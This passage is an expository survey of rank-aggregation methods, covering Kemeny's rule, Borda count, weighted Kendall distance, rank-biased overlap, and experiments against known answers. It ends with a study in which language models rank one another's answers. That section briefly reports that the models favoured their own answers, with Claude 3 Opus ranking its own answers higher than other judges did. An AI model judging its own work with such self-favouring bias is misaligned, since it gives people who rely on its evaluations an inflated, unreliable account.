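The same paper shows that a bounded approximation factor doesn't guarantee similar rankings. A Kemeny ranking's squared total is always at most twice the smallest possible, yet the Kemeny ranking and the one that minimizes the squared total can agree on only one pair of items.

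### Good and bad voters count the same

An unweighted average gives an expert's ballot and a careless one equal weight, as an election requires. Search engines, however, differ in the pages they index and the methods they use, and Desarkar and colleagues point out that an engine's quality can vary from one query to the next.

Differences in voter quality can change the best ranking under the Mallows model, in which a ballot's probability falls with its distance from a true ranking. If each voter has a different noise setting θ, the most probable true ranking minimizes the sum of θ times distance. In the five-voter example, suppose θ is w for the two voters who rank b, c, a and 1 for the three who rank a, b, c. The total is 4w for a, b, c, 3 + 2w for b, a, c and 6 for b, c, a, so the best ranking changes from a, b, c to b, c, a when w passes 1.5.

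If the three voters misjudge one pair in three, the ranking b, c, a is the better estimate of the truth as long as the other two have an error rate below about 26%, which is only a modest difference in skill. Yet its average Kendall correlation with the ballots is 0.20, against 0.47 for a, b, c.

The weights are hard to find. Desarkar and colleagues estimate them separately for each query, without human judgements. They also found that ranking the methods by performance against human judgements gave a completely different order from ranking them by Kendall distance.

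### Ties and missing items

Kendall correlation has a single definition for two full rankings, but when rankings have ties or leave items out, we have to choose how to count the affected pairs. Suppose a voter ranks a first and ties b, c and d, and the combined ranking is a, b, c, d. The voter and the combined ranking agree on the three pairs that include a, and the voter has no preference on the other three.

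- If the score skips tied pairs, the correlation is 1.
- Under Kendall's own formula for ties, which Vigna extends, it is 0.71. The formula divides agreements minus disagreements by the square root of the product of the numbers of untied pairs in the two rankings, here 3/√(6 × 3).
- Under τ_X, the version from the tests of predicted rankings, it is 0.5.

How missing items are treated can change the value even more. For example, a voter lists only d and then a out of ten items, and a combined ranking puts d fifth and a sixth. If the ballot is an incomplete list, its only comparison matches the combined ranking, so the correlation is 1. If the ballot is a top-k list, it also places d and a above the other eight items, and the combined ranking reverses eight of those 16 comparisons. The correlation over the 17 pairs that the ballot orders is then (9 − 8)/17, or about 0.06.

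### Why the footrule is no cure

Spearman's footrule also treats changes at the top and bottom of a ranking alike, because it measures how far items move and not where they start. Swapping places 1 and 2 moves two items by one place each, for a distance of 2, and so does swapping places 9 and 10.

The footrule is also a plain sum over voters and gives every ballot the same weight. In the ten-voter example its total is 52 for Kemeny's choice and 60 for the Squared Kemeny choice, so it favours Kemeny's choice, as Kendall distance does. Its value depends on the convention for ties and missing items. Scoring with the footrule gives footrule aggregation the same kind of built-in advantage that Kendall distance gives Kemeny's rule. The footrule can also be worse than Kendall distance at separating rankings, as in the three-voter cycle.

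### Distances with weights

Kumar and Vassilvitskii (2010), in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, extend both Kendall's distance and Spearman's footrule in three ways. Item weights make misplacing a relevant page count more than misplacing an irrelevant one. Similarities between items let a swap of two near-duplicates add almost nothing to the distance. Position weights make moves near the top count more.

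Position weighting starts with a weight for each swap of neighbouring places. Each item gets the average weight of the swaps between its old and new places, and each reversed pair adds the product of its two items' averages to the distance. For example, with the ballots a, b, c and b, c, a, let swapping places 1 and 2 have weight 1 and swapping places 2 and 3 have weight 0.5. Item a moves through both swaps and gets 0.75, b gets 1 and c gets 0.5. The reversed pairs are a with b and a with c, so the weighted Kendall distance is 0.75 + 0.375 = 1.125. The unweighted distance is 2.

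Kumar and Vassilvitskii prove that their generalised Kendall and footrule distances stay within a factor of 3 of each other. They also compared the order of results with the order of clicks for about 80,000 Yahoo searches. With weights that decline down the page, the two distances had a correlation of 0.978 across queries, against 0.960 without weights. The weighted distances are therefore consistent with each other, but this doesn't show that either one matches what users want. With weights, an item's contribution to the footrule also depends on the other items, so the matching algorithm no longer finds the best ranking.

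Farnoud and colleagues start from Kemeny's axioms, which single out Kendall distance. One of them requires distances to add up along every direct route between two rankings. Three items in reverse order can return to their proper order by two routes. One swaps places 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. The other swaps 2 and 3, then 1 and 2, then 2 and 3 again. Both routes must have the same length, which is possible only if the two swaps add the same distance. The same argument applies all the way down the list, so every swap of neighbours must add the same distance, and the axiom rules out giving extra weight to the top.

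The weighted Kendall distance relaxes the axiom so that distances need to add up along only one route. It is the smallest total weight of neighbour swaps that turn one ranking into the other. In a ranking of the ten best cities to live in, exchanging Melbourne and Vienna in places 1 and 2 has a weight of 1. If each swap has 0.9 times the weight of the one above it, exchanging Toronto and Calgary in places 4 and 5 should have a weight of 0.9³, or 0.73. The paper gives 0.66, which is the weight for places 5 and 6.

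Giving more weight to swaps near the top of a ranking can change the winner. In one of the paper's examples, two of five voters put candidate 4 first and two put it last. Kemeny's rule ranks it second, behind candidate 1, which three of the five voters prefer to it. When each swap counts two-thirds as much as the one above it, candidate 4 comes first, because its last places matter less. People who want to reward strong support will like this, but it overrules the majority who prefer candidate 1.

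When the weights decline down the list, a computer can calculate the distance quickly. Combining many rankings is harder, but Farnoud and colleagues bound the distance with a weighted footrule that depends only on each item's positions in the two rankings being compared. The matching algorithm can therefore minimize this footrule, and the ranking it produces has a total distance from the input rankings at most twice the smallest possible.

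### Rank-biased overlap

Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, designed rank-biased overlap (RBO) for lists that are incomplete or share only some of their items. It compares the top 1 of the two lists, then the top 2, the top 3 and so on. At each depth d it takes the share A(d) of items that the two lists have in common, and then averages these shares with declining weights:

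RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × A(d), summing over depths d = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The persistence p, a number between 0 and 1, can be read as the chance that a reader who has looked at one result goes on to the next, so a reader with p = 0.9 looks at ten results on average. Kriebel (2024) describes persistence as setting how much the higher-ranked items matter.

The table compares the measures on a correct list of ten and four altered versions of it. The weighted Kendall distance gives each swap 0.9 times the weight of the one above it, and lower values mean closer agreement.

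| Change to the list | Kendall correlation | AP correlation | RBO, p = 0.9 | Weighted Kendall distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap places 1 and 2 | 0.956 | 0.778 | 0.900 | 1.00 |
| Swap places 9 and 10 | 0.956 | 0.975 | 0.995 | 0.43 |
| Move the first item to last place | 0.600 | 0.778 | 0.768 | 6.13 |
| Reverse the whole list | −1 | −1 | 0.512 | 26.39 |

RBO gives a complete reversal of a ten-item list a score of 0.51, because the two lists contain the same items and overlap fully by the end. Vigna objects that RBO is not a correlation, since reversing a list doesn't give a fixed minimum. He also argues that exponentially declining weights suit short lists but would flatten the differences between very long ones.

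The RBO score also depends on p. At p = 0.5, swapping the top two places lowers RBO to 0.5, while swapping the bottom two leaves it above 0.999. But RBO can compare lists with different lengths and different items, whereas Kendall correlation can only compare the items they share. In *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings*, Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues provide software that can also compare unordered sets with rankings or with each other.

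### The case for Kendall correlation

All these repairs require somebody to decide how much the top matters. *Weighting by Tying* (2023) lists several further measures that emphasise the top, each with its own weighting. In another example from Farnoud and colleagues, candidate 4 wins if each swap counts two-thirds as much as the one above it, and candidate 1 wins if it counts one-third as much. A researcher who picks the weights after seeing the ballots could therefore pick the winner. Kendall correlation has no weights to choose for full rankings, so two researchers with the same rankings get the same number.

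Kendall correlation is easy to explain. It is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Kumar and Vassilvitskii give this simplicity as one reason it has stayed prominent despite its well-known faults. Its sampling distribution is also known, so a researcher can test whether a correlation is larger than chance would produce. Yilmaz and colleagues had not yet worked out the distribution of AP correlation when they proposed it.

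Kendall correlation needs only the rankings. Under the Mallows model, the ranking with the highest average correlation is also the one most likely to be the true order, so the score measures more than agreement. But the model assumes a true order exists, and 5,000 people's tastes in sushi probably don't have one.

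## Tests against a known answer

Agreement with the ballots cannot show that a combined ranking is correct, because the voters may share the same mistakes. A stronger test compares the combined ranking with an answer that does not come from the ballots. Researchers have obtained such answers by asking people to judge how relevant each search result is, by giving voters tasks that have a correct order, and by choosing an order themselves and generating noisy votes around it.

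Each design has a weakness. Relevance judgments let researchers test on real search results, but they sort pages into only a few grades, so many pairs of pages have no correct order. Tasks such as sorting pictures by number of dots have a complete correct order and produce real human errors, though people may make different errors when they rank job applicants. Simulations can produce any number of votes, but the results depend on the kind of noise the researchers choose.

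### Relevance judgments on search results

Desarkar and colleagues compared five methods on four search datasets. MQ2007 and MQ2008 contain ready-made rankings to combine. The Yahoo and Microsoft datasets instead contain numerical features of each document, such as its PageRank, so the researchers sorted the documents by each feature and used each order as a ballot.

QSORT is a pivoting method that aims for a low Kendall distance. The equal-votes method gives a document one point each time a ranking puts it above another document. The weighted-votes method, which the researchers designed, first estimates how good each ranking is. It lowers a ranking's weight for every pair on which that ranking contradicts the majority, then scores each document by adding up the weights of the votes the document wins.

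The table gives each method's average Kendall distance from the ballots, where lower is better, followed by its mean NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain). NDCG adds up the relevance of the listed documents, giving less weight to those further down, and divides by the total for a perfect order, so higher is better.

| Method | Yahoo | Microsoft | MQ2007 | MQ2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted votes | 0.346, 0.489 | 0.237, 0.389 | 0.409, 0.360 | 0.405, 0.445 |
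| Equal votes | 0.311, 0.444 | 0.216, 0.381 | 0.379, 0.335 | 0.357, 0.425 |
| Borda count | 0.307, 0.442 | 0.218, 0.378 | 0.330, 0.322 | 0.275, 0.390 |
| MC4 | 0.306, 0.430 | 0.217, 0.372 | 0.345, 0.309 | 0.287, 0.372 |
| QSORT | 0.151, 0.433 | 0.214, 0.367 | 0.307, 0.256 | 0.244, 0.294 |

QSORT agrees most closely with the ballots, with the lowest Kendall distance on every dataset, but it has the lowest NDCG on three of the four. The weighted method has the highest Kendall distance and the highest NDCG on all four. In 35 of the 40 pairwise comparisons between methods across the datasets, the method that agreed less with the ballots ranked relevant documents higher.

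Borda count comes third on mean NDCG on all four datasets, and also third on mean average precision, another measure of relevance. MC4 scores higher than Borda count on MQ2008, 0.203 to 0.198, on a measure that mainly rewards an early relevant result. MC4 had clearly beaten Borda count in the 2001 web experiments, which measured agreement with the engines' lists.

The two methods that scored above Borda count are closely related to it. Desarkar and colleagues call the equal-votes method a variant of Copeland's rule, but it adds up pairwise votes instead of counting beaten rivals. Borda scores also count pairwise votes, so the two methods would give the same order on complete lists without ties. The gap between them is largest where the lists omit the most documents. In the Microsoft data, an average of 90% of the rankings order each pair of documents, and equal votes lead Borda count by only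 0.003. In MQ2008 the share is 18% and the lead is 0.035. The lead probably comes from how each method treats missing documents, as in many of the earlier comparisons.

Desarkar and colleagues tested their own method and tuned its setting β on part of the same data. The method ignores a pair of documents unless at least a share β of the rankings ordered it. With any β from 0 to 0.5, it beats the other four methods on mean NDCG on all four datasets, but at β = 1 the weighted method falls below Borda count on every dataset. The researchers copied the scores of one rival, a probabilistic model, from an earlier paper, and on MQ2007 that model almost ties with theirs over the first two results (0.233 against 0.234).

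The ballots in the Microsoft data are made from 30 document features. Of these, 28 measure in some way how well the words of a document match the query, and the other two measure the importance of the page or site. A majority may therefore only reflect one signal counted many times. On the Yahoo data, QSORT's Kendall distance is half that of Borda count, while the gap on the other datasets is 2% to 11%. Desarkar and colleagues attribute QSORT's lead to its design, but that doesn't explain why the gap is so much wider on Yahoo.

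A method can also learn directly from the relevance judgments. One trained method reached a mean NDCG of 0.433 on MQ2007, compared with 0.360 for the weighted method, but on MQ2008 it scored 0.413 and the weighted method scored 0.445. With many judgments, learning from them can improve results more than choosing a better rule that uses only the rankings.

### Dots, puzzles and facts from memory

Mao, Procaccia and Chen (2013), in *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, ten cents to put four items in order. In one task, workers ordered pictures containing 200, 200 + x, 200 + 2x and 200 + 3x dots. In the other, they ordered sliding-tile puzzles by the number of moves needed to solve them. The researchers made the dot task harder by lowering x from 9 to 3, and the puzzle task harder by starting the puzzles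 further from the solution while keeping a gap of three moves between consecutive puzzles.

Each task had four levels of difficulty with 40 sets of items per level, and about 20 workers ranked each set. That gave 3,200 rankings per task. Mao and colleagues then drew random groups of ten voters and applied five rules:

- Borda count and Kemeny's rule
- plurality, which counts first places
- maximin, which orders items by their worst result in a pairwise contest
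- a Thurstone model, which gives each item a strength on a scale and assumes that voters perceive the strengths with normally distributed errors.

The paper reports error rates only in charts, so the figures here are approximate. The rules put the wrong item first in roughly 10% to 50% of the groups, compared with 75% for a random choice. On average, they put about 0.6 to 1.8 of the six pairs in the wrong order, compared with 3 for a random order.

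In recovering the complete order, Borda count, Kemeny's rule and the Thurstone model did about equally well, and plurality and maximin did clearly worse. When the task was to find only the best item, Borda count was consistently among the rules that made the most mistakes, significantly so at several levels of difficulty, while plurality was never the worst. Mao and colleagues therefore recommend Borda count for a complete ranking and plurality, which also needs only one vote from each person, for a single choice.

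One possible reason is that careless voters who rank the correct item last can keep it out of first place under Borda count, as in the earlier twelve-item example, whereas under plurality it doesn't matter how low they rank it.

Uneven effort is a plausible explanation for the puzzle results. Some workers used pencil and paper, at least one built a physical puzzle, and a few wrote programs to find the exact number of moves. The researchers found the result more surprising for the dots, where extra effort helps less and they had expected voters to be alike.

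An earlier version of the study, Mao, Procaccia and Chen's *Social Choice for Human Computation* (2012), reported that more intricate rules significantly outperformed basic ones. The 2013 paper replaced it and corrected an error in how the program broke ties for Kemeny's rule. Tie-breaking matters in small groups because ties are common. If each voter orders a pair correctly 60% of the time, ten voters split five to five on it about one time in five.

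The dots data are public, but PrefLib merges the 40 sets at each level of difficulty into one file of about 800 rankings. A rule that often fails with ten voters may make no mistakes with 800, so a test on the merged files is much easier than the original experiment.

People also make mistakes when they recall facts. Steyvers, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *The Wisdom of Crowds in the Recollection of Order Information*, asked 78 students to order ten items for each of 17 questions, such as US presidents by date or rivers by length. A random order gets 22.5 of the 45 pairs wrong on average.

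| Answer | Average number of wrong pairs out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Thurstone model that allows for guessing | 7.29 |
| Mallows model that allows for guessing | 7.29 |
| Borda count | 7.47 |
| Best single student over all questions | 7.8 |
| Most common answer | 9.67 |
| Average student | 13.3 |

Borda count made just over half as many errors as the average student and slightly fewer than the best student, whom nobody could have identified before marking the answers. The most common answer was exactly right for the presidents and for US holidays. But on eight of the 17 questions no two students gave the same order, so there was no most common answer.

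Both models assume that some students know something about the topic and others guess at random, and they estimate which students are guessing from the rankings alone. Their advantage over Borda count totals only three pairs across all 17 questions. Borda count did worse than each model on seven questions and better on six or seven, depending on the model. On the Ten Commandments, where the Thurstone model classified 32% of students as guessers, Borda count made 12 errors and the models made 7 and 8. On teams' Super Bowl appearances, Borda count made 10 and the models made 15 and 16. The experiment did not include Kemeny's rule, which the Mallows model would reduce to if it treated all students alike.

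Lee, Steyvers and Miller (2014), in *A Cognitive Model for Aggregating People's Rankings*, extended the Thurstone model to estimate each person's expertise. They applied it to 23 datasets, including most of the earlier questions and some predictions, such as the final order of sports teams. They report "some evidence" that it outperforms Borda count. When 26 people ordered 44 US presidents, both methods did as well as the best participants, and the model came slightly closer than Borda count to the true order.

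When people ordered the presidents, the model's estimate of each person's noise had a correlation of 0.95 with their number of errors, although the model had no access to the correct order. The model can estimate expertise this way when knowledgeable people agree with one another and the others err in different directions. If most people make the same mistake, the model overestimates their expertise. On a few questions, including the Super Bowl and the populations of European cities, a sizeable group of participants did much better than the model.

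### Votes simulated around a planted order

Mao and colleagues also tested their five rules on votes simulated from the Mallows and Thurstone models, with 100,000 groups of ten voters ranking four items at each level of noise. Borda count was almost always the best of the simple rules, both for finding the winner and for recovering the complete order. Kemeny's rule did slightly better only in the Mallows model when voters ordered more than 60% of pairs correctly. Plurality was consistently the worst at finding the winner, the opposite of what happened with human voters. A designer relying on these two standard models of voter error would therefore have chosen the wrong rule for picking a single item.

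Kemeny's rule finds the most probable order under the Mallows model, yet it loses to Borda count on Mallows votes. This can happen because the order most likely to be exactly right need not have the fewest expected mistakes. In the five-voter example, three voters rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a. Suppose each voter judges a pair correctly five times in nine, and all six orders are equally likely before the votes are seen. Each order then has the following probability of being correct.

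| Correct order | Probability |
|---|---|
| a, b, c | 31% |
| b, a, c | 25% |
| b, c, a | 20% |
| a, c, b | 10% |
| c, a, b | 8% |
| c, b, a | 6% |

The Kemeny ranking a, b, c is the most probable order, but the Borda winner, b, is more likely than a to be the best item. The two orders that begin with b have a total probability of 44%, against 41% for the two that begin with a. The Borda ranking b, a, c also has slightly fewer expected wrong pairs, 1.08 against 1.10. If voters judge more than about 59% of pairs correctly, a becomes more likely to be the best item. The economist H. Peyton Young showed that, for any number of voters and items, Borda count is the rule most likely to pick the best item if the voters are noisy enough.

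*Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters, 2023) used simulated votes to compare three ways of turning scores into a ranking. The usual way sorts the candidates by score. The sequential-winner method puts the top scorer first, deletes that candidate from every ballot, recalculates the scores and repeats. The sequential-loser method puts the lowest scorer last, deletes that candidate, recalculates and repeats. With plurality scoring, the sequential-loser method is instant-runoff voting. The paper simulated 10,000 elections, each with 100 voters and 10 candidates, at each of 11 noise levels in the Mallows model.

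With plurality points, the sequential-winner method came closest to the Kemeny ranking at every level of noise. When voters agree strongly, almost all of them put the same candidate first, and most candidates have no first places. Sorting by score and eliminating losers therefore both leave most of the order to random tie-breaking. Removing the winner each round lets the next-best candidate collect first places.

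The full version of the paper, *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (2022), includes an example in which picking winners one at a time goes wrong. Three voters rank a, b, c, two rank b, c, a and two rank c, b, a. Item a has the most first places, so the sequential-winner method returns a, b, c. But four of the seven voters prefer both b and c to a, so Kemeny's rule puts a last.

Boehmer and colleagues present their result as evidence that picking winners one at a time is the best way to find the "true" ranking. But their experiment measured distance from the Kemeny ranking, not from the planted order. The difference matters more when votes are noisier. The full version of their paper reports that when the average voter gets a quarter of the pairs wrong, the average distance between the sequential-winner ranking and the Kemeny ranking is 0.004, or one pair in 250. A rough calculation suggests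 that the Kemeny ranking would differ from the planted order on about one pair in 300, so it is a good substitute at that noise level. It is a poor substitute when votes are nearly random, as Ali and Meila's simulation showed, where the ranking that best fitted the votes differed from the one that generated them.

The advantage of picking winners also depends on plurality points. With Borda points, all three methods were about equally close to the Kemeny ranking. Their distance from it rose from 0 with identical votes to about 0.1 with random ones. A Borda score uses every position on the ballot, so deleting one candidate changes the others' scores only a little. With veto points, which count only last places, eliminating losers works better.

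The full version also reports that eliminating losers agrees with Kemeny's rule most often at the top of the ranking, while picking winners agrees with it most often at the bottom. Each method fills those places last, when few candidates remain and a count of first places is close to a majority vote. Eliminating losers is therefore better for finding a single winner, even though picking winners gives the better complete ranking.

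### Language models ranking one another's answers

*LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026; first posted in October 2025) used language models as the voters. Six models from 2024, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and three of Anthropic's Claude, answered the same questions. Each model then ranked all six answers, including its own, without being told which model wrote which. The researchers combined the six rankings for each question and compared the result with the models' order on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

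The table gives the average Kendall correlation between each of eight rules and the human order. The last column averages the paper's figures for eight sets of questions, which cover mathematics, programming, general knowledge, Chinese exams, following instructions and creative writing.

| Rule | School mathematics | Creative writing | Average of eight sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny's rule | 0.597 | 0.424 | 0.49 |
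| Dodgson's rule | 0.560 | 0.406 | 0.47 |
| Highest total Kendall correlation | 0.584 | 0.381 | 0.46 |
| Copeland's rule | 0.568 | 0.368 | 0.44 |
| Borda count | 0.563 | 0.338 | 0.43 |
| Highest total Spearman correlation | 0.555 | 0.312 | 0.42 |
| Average position | 0.535 | 0.296 | 0.40 |
| Instant-runoff voting | see below | −0.153 | −0.10 (seven sets) |
| Best single judge | 0.496 | 0.368 | 0.42 |

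Dodgson's rule orders items by the fewest swaps of neighbouring items on the ballots that each would need to beat all its rivals. The best single judge is the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Kemeny's rule beat Borda count on all eight sets, with an average gap equivalent to about 0.4 of a pair out of 15 per question.

If every judge ranks every answer, Borda count, average position and the highest total Spearman correlation are the same rule, so their rows in the table should be identical. Their averages run from 0.40 to 0.43. Kemeny's rule and the highest total Kendall correlation are also the same rule on full rankings, but their averages are 0.49 and 0.46. These differences must come from ties, missing ranks or programming, and they are about half as large as the gap between Kemeny's rule and Borda count.

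Gao and colleagues explain that their Kemeny program can use incomplete rankings, while the Kendall program discards them. In their illustration, adding an incomplete ballot changes the order of two models. But the six judges then split three to three on the pair, so the supposed improvement is the result of an arbitrary tie-break.

The paper's small example of Kemeny's rule is also wrong. For the ballots ABC, BAC and CAB, it gives the answer BAC, which has a total distance of 4. The ranking ABC has a total distance of only 3, and a majority of ballots agree with it on every pair. The mistake may be only in the text, but it is a reason to check the program independently.

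The figures for instant-runoff voting are even less reliable. Its reported average on school mathematics is 0.464, but the quartiles printed beneath it imply an average of at most 0.40. Its correlation is negative on most of the other sets. With six voters and six answers, many answers get no first-place votes, so ties could push its correlation towards zero, but they would not make it systematically worse than chance.

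The judges varied widely in skill, which may be why Kemeny's rule did better than Borda count here. The average correlation with the human order was 0.42 for the best judge and 0.10 for the worst, Claude 3.5 Haiku. A bad judge who ranks a strong answer last sets it back five places in the Borda total, but only one vote in each of its pairwise contests. The models also favoured their own answers. On one set, Claude 3 Opus gave its own answers an average rank of 3.2, while the other judges gave them 4.1. Leaving out the self-rankings changed each model's average Kemeny rank on that set by at most a third of a place.

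The human order is a weak reference for single questions because Chatbot Arena ranks the models' general standing, and its voters never saw these particular answers. If a weaker model writes the best answer to a question, a perfect judge who ranks that answer first loses marks. Even a perfect judge therefore could not score 1 on every question, and nobody knows how high it could score.

Gao and colleagues avoid some of this by averaging the Kemeny rankings over all the questions in a set, which amounts to a Borda count with questions as the voters. The overall order has a Kendall correlation of 0.867 with the human order on both school mathematics and creative writing, which means that one pair in 15 is in the wrong order. Ranking the models by how many questions they answered correctly gives a correlation of only 0.086 on school mathematics. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, accuracy has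 a correlation of 0.894 and the combined rankings 0.733, although Gao and colleagues claim that the combined rankings do better than accuracy on every benchmark.

### Where Borda count gains and loses

How well Borda count compares with other methods depends on the test design. It does well at recovering a complete order from voters of similar skill, and it can beat Kemeny's rule on noisy votes simulated from a Mallows model. It does worse when only the winner matters and the voters are people, and when some judges are much better than others. In the earlier gene-list simulations, it also fell behind as the lists became more unequal in quality.

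The differences among the better rules are small compared with the gain from combining rankings at all. On the memory questions, Borda count removed about six of the average student's 13 errors, and the fitted models removed 0.2 more. The language-model study is an exception, because its best single judge did almost as well as Borda count. A user who can identify the best judge in advance may gain little from averaging in five weaker ones.

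Direct comparisons of Borda count and Kemeny's rule against a known answer are also few and small. Mao and colleagues used four items and Gao and colleagues used six, so most errors are swaps among a few positions. Desarkar and colleagues used long lists but did not compute Kemeny rankings. They used QSORT instead, which only approximately minimizes Kendall distance.

None of these experiments included footrule aggregation. The closest rule, in the language-model study, maximises total Spearman correlation, but that is another version of Borda count. The footrule's resistance to a few extreme ballots might be useful where voters differ in skill, as the puzzle solvers and language models did, but these studies did not measure it.
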